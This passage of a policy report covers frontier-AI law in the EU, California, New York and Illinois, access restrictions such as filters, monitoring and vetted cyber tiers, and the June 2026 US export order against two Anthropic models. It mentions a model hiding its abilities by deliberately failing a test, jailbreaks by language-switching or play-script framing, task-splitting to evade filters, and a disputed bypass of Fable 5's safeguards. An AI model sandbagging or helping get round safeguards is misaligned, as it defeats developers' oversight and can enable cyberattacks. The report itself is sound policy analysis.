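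SB 53 has no rule for treating a low score from a model that may be hiding its abilities. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Deliberately failing a virology test might qualify, but a developer could argue that such a test is neither a control nor a form of monitoring.

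A rule could also regulate models because they are unfamiliar. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this to American chemicals law, under which any substance missing from an official list counts as new and needs approval. Models would leave the category once regulators understood them. This arguably puts the burden of uncertainty where it belongs, on new models, but someone would still have to decide how different a model must be to count as new.

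### Company size

Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts. A regulator can use it to tell whether a developer can afford lawyers and testers, but can learn almost nothing from it about the developer's models. SB 53 therefore uses revenue only to sort companies that have already trained a frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large frontier developers". Most of the law's duties apply only to companies that meet both conditions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The law counts affiliates' revenue together, so a company can't get under the threshold by splitting itself up.

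A start-up that has spent billions of dollars of investors' money on training but doesn't yet sell much would escape the stricter duties under California's revenue threshold. New York's original law would have covered it. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* says the law applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's. Companies now face the same test in both states, but it is worse at identifying well-funded laboratories with few customers.

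California's legislators knew that SB 53 might miss dangerous models. The law's findings say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may be needed as a result.

### Designation by an official

A rule can let officials name individual models instead of relying on a formula. The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers test results, autonomy and access to tools, among other things. It also considers reach, which it presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, according to the copy of the criteria at artificialintelligenceact.eu. A fault or weak safeguard affects more people when a model is widely used, although wide use doesn't make the model better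 at designing weapons.

Designation is the most flexible trigger and could catch a distilled model that falls below every threshold. But an official has to notice the model, which may happen only after its release, and a company can't reliably predict the decision. An official may also favour some companies over others, or act because of one alarming news story. The US government uses designation in a voluntary testing programme it set up in June 2026. The director of the NSA determines which models the programme covers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

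American agencies that write or update binding definitions also have to persuade the courts. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small, and lost because judges at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that an agency's definition is now much more likely to survive a legal challenge if Congress has explicitly told the agency to define the term.

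### The definitions in the EU and three states

As of early December 2026, only the EU and California have such definitions in force. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| In effect | August 2025 (enforcement from August 2026) | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (audits from 2028) |
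| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Can a model below it count? | Yes, through tests or designation | No | No | No |
| Revenue threshold for stricter duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's law has changed most since it first passed. The original version also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such clause. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%. Congress is considering a draft bill with similar definitions, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares it with the state laws.

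According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states define "catastrophic risk" almost identically. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human supervision.

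The last condition seems to exclude cases where a criminal closely supervises a model while it breaks into a power grid, although this sort of misuse worries many supporters of capability limits. The definition also excludes risks from information that is available in similar form from other sources. Other AI models do not count as sources, so a developer cannot excuse its model by saying that a rival's gives the same answers.

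The laws also differ in how easily they can be changed. The European Commission can amend its compute threshold without a new act of parliament. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but a California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed this power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

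The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* directs the department to aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before they start training. These are good qualities in a law, but they strongly favour compute over tested capabilities. California may therefore keep a compute threshold even if it becomes a worse guide to which models are dangerous.

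### Mostly duties to disclose

The state laws mainly require developers to publish information and manage risks. Developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish their frameworks and summarise their risk assessments. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy. None of the three laws bans the release of models above a set level of capability.

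Under New York's law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not what the model can do. Illinois will require a similar filing.

A developer's own framework can still restrict a model. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, and New York can fine a company that doesn't. If a framework promises to withhold any model that gives expert help with nerve agents, releasing such a model would break the law. But the company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Without such a promise, a company could find this ability in its model, publish a summary of the finding and release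 the model without violating SB 53.

The European Commission has been able to use its power to restrict AI models since 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. But a model that exceeds the compute threshold can stay on the EU market if its provider meets its duties.

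## How can access be narrowed without withdrawing a model?

The laws described so far largely let developers choose how to limit a dangerous model. Nearly all current methods depend on keeping the model on computers that the developer or a partner controls. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named this arrangement and argued that the developer must restrict what people can do with the model and prevent them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to escape the restrictions. Preventing such tampering is much easier with a cloud service than with software that runs on a user's own machine.

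### Refusals and filters

The simplest restriction is to train the model to decline harmful requests. This stops people who ask openly and then give up, but the model will also decline some harmless requests that look similar. Clifford writes in *Preventing AI Misuse* that refusals were weak in the days of GPT-4, and that users got around them by switching to another language or by presenting a request as part of a script for a play. Users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release, although OpenAI had spent six months on safety work beforehand.

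Filters give an attacker a second obstacle besides the model itself. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and building advanced AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Fable could refuse such a request, or hand it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the weaker model took over in less than 5 percent of sessions, and testers found no universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request.

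Five percent is an average over all users, most of whom never ask a chatbot about computer security. People who work in security are affected much more. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that its public models block most cyber work. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in a test of 50 security tasks, the public safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 stopped every one at the first prompt.

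Users can also trigger a filter without typing anything suspicious. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes how Opus 5.5 stopped partway through an answer in the middle of a session and a weaker model took over. He explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. According to the message he received, they sometimes flag work unrelated to security.

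Developers can make filters more precise by blocking narrower kinds of work. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected the filters on a later model, Opus 5, to intervene about 85 percent less often than Fable's. Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, but not to scan compiled programs for them, test a system by breaking into it, or write code that exploits a flaw. Treating source code differently from compiled programs makes some sense, because a program's owner usually has the source code and an attacker often has only the compiled version. But this doesn't give defenders an advantage with open-source software, because anyone can read its source code.

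Even a precise filter can miss an attacker who splits a job into steps that each look harmless. To catch this, a provider has to examine several requests together.

### Monitoring and identity checks

A provider that monitors accounts can warn users who keep triggering the filters, reduce their access or ban them. Clifford points out that monitoring also reveals new methods of misuse, so the provider can improve its other safeguards. But monitoring usually works only after somebody has tried to misuse the model. That may be soon enough to stop a fraudster who needs thousands of messages, but it could be too late if a single answer can lead to serious harm.

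Monitoring also requires records of what people ask. According to Forrester, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. This rule excludes some firms that have done nothing suspicious, because they handle secrets that they can't leave on another company's computers for a month. Forrester also warns that data kept for safety monitoring could become visible to governments.

One reason to check identities is that a banned user could otherwise open another account under a different name. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, asks individuals for a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. These checks deter people who need to stay anonymous, but also turn away honest users who lack the right documents or don't want to share them.

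Identity checks show who a customer is, but that is only a rough guide to what they intend. The checks also fail if a verified customer resells access or a criminal steals the account. To make theft harder, Anthropic requires organisations in its programme to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days.

### Theft of the weights

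All these safeguards fail against somebody who has stolen the model's weights. Foreign intelligence services and dishonest employees are the most likely to manage this, so securing the weights stops far fewer people than a filter does, but a single theft could undo every other safeguard. Ordinary users lose almost nothing when the weights are secured, although customers can't run the model on their own machines and outside researchers can't study its internal workings.

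A rival can also try to copy a model's abilities through distillation, without touching the weights, which is why Fable's filters look for it.

Unauthorised users may already have accessed Claude Mythos. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* links to a news report with a headline to that effect. The headline alone doesn't establish how they got in or what they did, and it doesn't suggest that anyone took the weights. Unauthorised use of a service is less serious than theft of the model, because the provider can cut off the users' access.

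### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also release a model to some people before others. OpenAI did a version of this in 2019, when it published GPT-2 in stages. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, later proposed using the order of release to favour defenders, a strategy they named "differential access" in 2025, according to Lawfare. The strategy ranges from promoting access to low-risk capabilities to denying access to dangerous ones by default. Even at the strict end, defenders get priority so that they can prepare before attackers get similar capabilities.

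Anthropic tried this on a large scale in April 2026 through a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June.

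In the same announcement, Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, the limited version of Mythos 5. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company had become more confident in those safeguards. But Anthropic had said that safeguards needed to be strong and precise, and Fable's filters gave up a lot of precision. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Penn said that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filters might catch some legitimate security work.

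After the June government order interrupted access to both models, Anthropic added a way to benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers can't prompt Mythos themselves, so they can't ask it to write an attack. An attacker could still use a list of flaws, so this works only if customers scan just their own code.

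### Who gets in

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier arrangements with three tiers of vetted access. Glasswing's members moved to the highest one.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
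| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government. For the middle tier, an organisation must confirm that it carries out background checks and controls its employees' devices. An established testing firm also needs some proof of its work, such as an accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference, among other things. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates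 its policies.

The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. In the test with 50 security tasks, Opus 5.5 still blocked 46 for users with Defense Access. With Red Team Access, the middle tier, it blocked none and completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. For tasks like these, Red Team Access therefore relies almost entirely on vetting and monitoring. If one of an organisation's 75 users is dishonest, or a criminal takes over the account, the filters will probably do little to prevent misuse.

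OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, works in a similar way. OpenAI refuses vetted defenders less often but still restricts requests that could cause real-world harm. It assesses applicants on their identity, their intended use, the risks, and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version at the time, went to a smaller group with stricter identity checks. Lawfare describes OpenAI as favouring wider distribution with graduated safeguards, whereas Anthropic began with a small group. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach.

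### Complaints about exclusion

These programmes give two companies a great deal of influence over who can defend themselves well. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm without access may have to compete with one that has it. The developers decide which firms to admit, and they also earn money from those firms. A public body could choose instead, but it would have its own favourites and would probably be slower.

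Foreign governments have a similar complaint. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI got access to Mythos and that Anthropic offered it to the EU after talks. OpenAI also decided to give the European Commission access to its cyber model. Most other countries had access to neither model, although their banks and power grids are exposed to the same attacks.

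Access may also go to the wrong defenders. Lawfare argues that neither company has a concrete plan for helping the organisations that most need it. A small hospital may have nobody who could use Mythos, even if Anthropic granted the hospital access. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call both programmes important but limited, and want the federal government to expand them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more sceptical. It argues that defenders still mainly need to find and patch flaws, and that other measures would reduce the threat more effectively than tiering access.

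Participants may not have been free to tell others what they found, either. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). This is a strong objection, because a flaw in one company's software often affects thousands of others. But full details can help attackers until a repair is ready, so some limits on publication are reasonable.

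Anthropic's October tiers address part of the criticism. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software can now apply for Defense Access, but still not for the higher tiers. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days.

### Vetted access in biology

Biology has a smaller version of the same arrangement. Forrester reports that Anthropic gave approved biology researchers access to Mythos 5, while Fable's filters blocked some biology and chemistry requests from the public. Developers have also paid outsiders to attack such filters. For an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

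The few months' head start that vetted access gives defenders is worth less in biology than in software. A software company that learns of a flaw can often repair it within weeks and send the repair to its users. Nobody can do that for the human body, and vaccines and drugs take much longer to develop. Vetted access is still useful in biology because it lets researchers continue work that the public filters would block.

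### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The case for giving cybersecurity defenders a head start depends on their using it to repair their systems. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

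By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks it is an undercount. Outsiders can't tell from it how many of those flaws the partners have fixed.

The public record is better for open-source software, and much less encouraging. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said the count was low because many of the reports were recent, some repairs were made without public notice, and the maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

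Five months later, maintainers had not caught up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger, which appears to cover these open-source scans rather than the partners' own code. On 2 November the ledger's total was 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were listed individually. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 5,276 remained after duplicates and withdrawn findings were removed. The ledger marked only 217 as fixed, or about 4 percent, and 15 of those were new since early September.

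That percentage probably makes the programme look worse than it is. More than 4,600 of the listed findings had appeared in the previous eight weeks, so maintainers had had little time to deal with them. The ledger also seems to omit some repairs. VulnCheck, a security company, traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and such entries often appear around the time a repair does. But even if all 442 were on the ledger and maintainers had fixed every one, they would make up only about 8 percent of the listed findings.

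Duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 over the same eight weeks. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding sits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. Some duplicates may therefore no longer be dangerous, but the duplicates also suggest that defenders were losing their lead, since attackers can find the same flaws.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442, which it considers a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence, because few flaws would be exploited if the programme worked as intended, with Anthropic reporting them privately and maintainers repairing them before attackers learned of them.

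Many of the vulnerability reports are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Poireault reports that Stenberg had analysed 34 by early November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed but minor. Curl is only one project, so its error rate may not be typical. Anthropic claims that 94.2 percent of its findings are real, but that rate appears to cover findings that people have already reviewed. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings. It had also begun letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which moves work to volunteers who were already short of time.

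Companies that repair their own code have done much better. In three weeks, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Anthropic's scanning tool with Opus 4.7, a model that was already public. So for many repairs, staff who can make the changes seem to matter more than access to the most advanced model. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source projects. The credits may speed up repairs if models can do more of the checking and patching.

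Anthropic (2026) said in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Even when a patch exists, users often take a long time to install it.

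## Who can lawfully block a model, and what happened when the US government did?

Developers themselves chose most of the limits on access described so far. A government needs legal authority to overrule those choices. The European Commission has had that authority since August 2026. In the United States, Congress has passed no law that lets an official block an AI model for being dangerous, so when the Trump administration wanted to restrict two models in June 2026, it used export controls. Congress wrote those controls to limit what leaves the country, and the government had never before used them to cut people off from a model that stayed on its developer's computers.

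### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a government review of the most advanced models for national security risks before their public release. ABC News reported that the review was voluntary for developers and could last up to a month. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the signing, when even a review begun on the day of the signing could have had about three weeks left.

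At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the company described the letter as an order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. It said the letter did not specify the security concern.

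Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the letter a little differently, as formally requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. This amounted to a ban until Commerce granted a licence.

On 26 June, a second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so the more dangerous model came back first. That order made sense because Mythos had a small number of known users, while anyone could sign up for Fable,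 whose safety depended on filters that officials no longer trusted.

OpenAI also limited a release that day. Mayer Brown, without naming OpenAI, reports that the company had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a few trusted partners whose names the government knew. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to offer the models more widely within weeks. Such a request needs no legal basis and leaves the developer nothing to appeal. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two newest models for two weeks.

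Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that he lifted them after the company added more safeguards. Little else is public about the terms. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office, describes a letter in which five Democratic senators complained in August that Commerce and Anthropic had negotiated "outside of public view". The senators were still asking what standards the administration used to decide that a model threatened national security.

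### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's version. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He thought the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and presented the export order as a reluctant last resort.

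Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. It said the tester had found a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor software flaws. The government had known about the flaws before Fable's release, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

Both sides agree that somebody got around the filters and that Fable then found flaws. They disagree about how much the same method could have unlocked. Anthropic's point about minor flaws is only partly reassuring, because a demonstration shows only the minimum a model can do. Mayer Brown's summary of press reports describes a method that unlocked the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them. If that is right, the flaws found in the demonstration hardly matter, but if the method worked only for requests to read and repair code, the government overreacted.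 Deciding which account is right would require technical details that the government did not release with its order.

In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 had performed about as well as Mythos Preview. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. An attacker who lost access to Fable could presumably have switched to one of those models, which greatly weakens the case for the restriction. The comparison isn't exact, since Mythos 5 was newer than Mythos Preview and may have been better.

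Singling out one company also raised suspicions about motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a decision the company was fighting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, writing that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. This does not show that Commerce acted out of spite, and a government with a grudge would probably not have restored the models within three weeks. But officials had published no criteria, so outsiders could not tell whether the decision was technical or political.

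### Can export law reach a model?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving such information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a lawful permanent resident.

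Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent these letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular buyers. This letter was unusual because it covered every foreigner in the world.

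According to Mayer Brown, the letter's legal grounds were a section of the 2018 Act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about items that might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

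How strong the government's case was depends on what exactly it was controlling, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

Export law applies most naturally to a model's weights, because they are the actual technology. But a control on weights would not affect customers who use the model through an API. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some researchers the company might need to repair its safeguards.

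A second possibility is to control particular answers. If Fable writes a working attack program for someone abroad, the answer may be information necessary for using a controlled cyber tool, and sending it may be an export. This is a plausible reading of the regulations, but it covers only a small fraction of what the model produces. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers. The legal question would then depend on the same disputed facts as the technical one. Mayer Brown adds that the letter never identified which controlled items the models were supposedly necessary for.

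The third possibility, which is closest to what the letter did, is that any foreign use of the running model counts as an export. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce authority over remote use of controlled technology. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this authority now. That is reasonable but not conclusive, and the advisory opinions are stronger evidence, since legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably has.

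If the government's reading is right, it applies well beyond Anthropic. Mayer Brown points out that any company whose cloud product can find software flaws could face the same treatment, and that firms might need licences for foreign engineers who merely maintain their AI systems. A narrower reading is that Commerce cared only about the models' ability to help with attacks. BIS could make that clear by publishing a control with stated technical limits, using the regulations' category for newly identified technologies. Developers would then know in advance which results would require a licence.

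Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it went beyond what Congress had authorised. How the case ended is unclear. Once Lutnick had lifted the controls, the court had no order left to block, so the suit may well never produce a ruling on remote access. Without one, Commerce could still send another letter on the same theory.

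### The rule that covered only weights

The Biden administration had taken a narrower approach. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, put model weights on the list of controlled items. A developer would have needed to consider the rule before sending controlled weights abroad. The rule did not try to control the use of models that stayed on American servers, so someone in Canada could have used a chatbot hosted there without needing to consider it.

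Accounts of what happened to the rule differ. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump "immediately rescinded" it on returning to office in January 2025. Just Security reports that Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. Mayer Brown, writing at the end of June 2026, says the administration had adopted a policy of not enforcing it. The last two accounts are compatible, since the administration announced a repeal in May 2025 and stopped enforcing the rule. Rozenshtein's date is wrong, and "rescinded" is probably too strong, because announcing a repeal does not itself repeal a rule.

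The administration gave up a published rule that covered model weights. A year later, it sent one company a private letter that covered far more. The rule would not have helped the administration in June 2026, because nobody was accused of exporting Fable's weights. But the rule applied to every developer, and a company could read it before deciding what to build.

### Voluntary review in practice

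Executive Order 14409 is still the official basis for federal review of new models, and it still describes participation as voluntary, but in practice developers can hardly treat it as optional. OpenAI held back its models in June because the government asked, and by August the advocacy group ARI was complaining that the administration regularly prevented releases on unstated criteria. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate proposal to require approval before the release of every advanced model as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If that is right, the United States already has something like a licensing system, but no statute defines who must apply, what the test is or how to challenge a refusal.

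A developer may be within its rights to decline a review, but it knows that Commerce can send a letter blocking its model at short notice. Even after the June order ended, it helped the government by making later requests much harder to refuse.

By mid-September the leading laboratories had also made voluntary commitments to be more open about their frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told Senate leaders that this was a step forward but not enough, arguing that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits.

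The White House has since moved some way towards requiring external audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That is a very short deadline, given that Illinois's law doesn't require audits until 2028. It also seems to add a requirement to a system that began as voluntary. Congress has not passed a law making any of this compulsory, so a later administration could drop the requirement as quickly as this one introduced it.

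### Attempts to write a law

Congress has tried to replace these improvised arrangements, with little success so far. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (July 2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the bill as written would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

In September three senators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill of their own. It would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and create a right to challenge such a decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.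 By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Three other proposals under discussion in early December would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act, has six sponsors, three from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of them, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since revised it, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that currently has support from both parties. The MONITOR Act comes from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff.

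| | FRONTIER | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Who can block | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval |
| When a model can be blocked | If it poses an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | If it seems unacceptably dangerous | Until it has approval |
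| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes | Approval required before release |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

FRONTIER has changed most on the last point. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says that version would have barred states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

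Under FRONTIER's July text, the largest developers would have to hire a private assessor that the government had licensed as independent of the AI industry. The assessor would report at least every six months and alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The licence and conflict-of-interest rules help, but the developer would still choose and pay its assessor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses a different proposal with private assessors, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories and that government testing might be faster and more independent. It also warns that requiring models to pass a federal check before release works only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up. Otherwise, models wait in a queue or officials approve them without much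 scrutiny.

Government testing would also make the government responsible for both the tests and the decision. An assessor who works for the Commerce Department might find it awkward to report that a model is safe after the Secretary has said it isn't. Private assessors might be reluctant to report that a client's model is unsafe, and it's not obvious which problem is worse.

The bills also differ on what counts as too dangerous. FRONTIER's private assessors would judge whether a developer has reduced its risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is close to the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and just as hard to calculate. The Secretary's emergency power depends only on whether there is a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, regardless of the model's benefits. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California,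 New York and Illinois do. Leaving out the benefits makes sense in a genuine emergency, but how broadly the power applies depends largely on how strictly officials read "impending".

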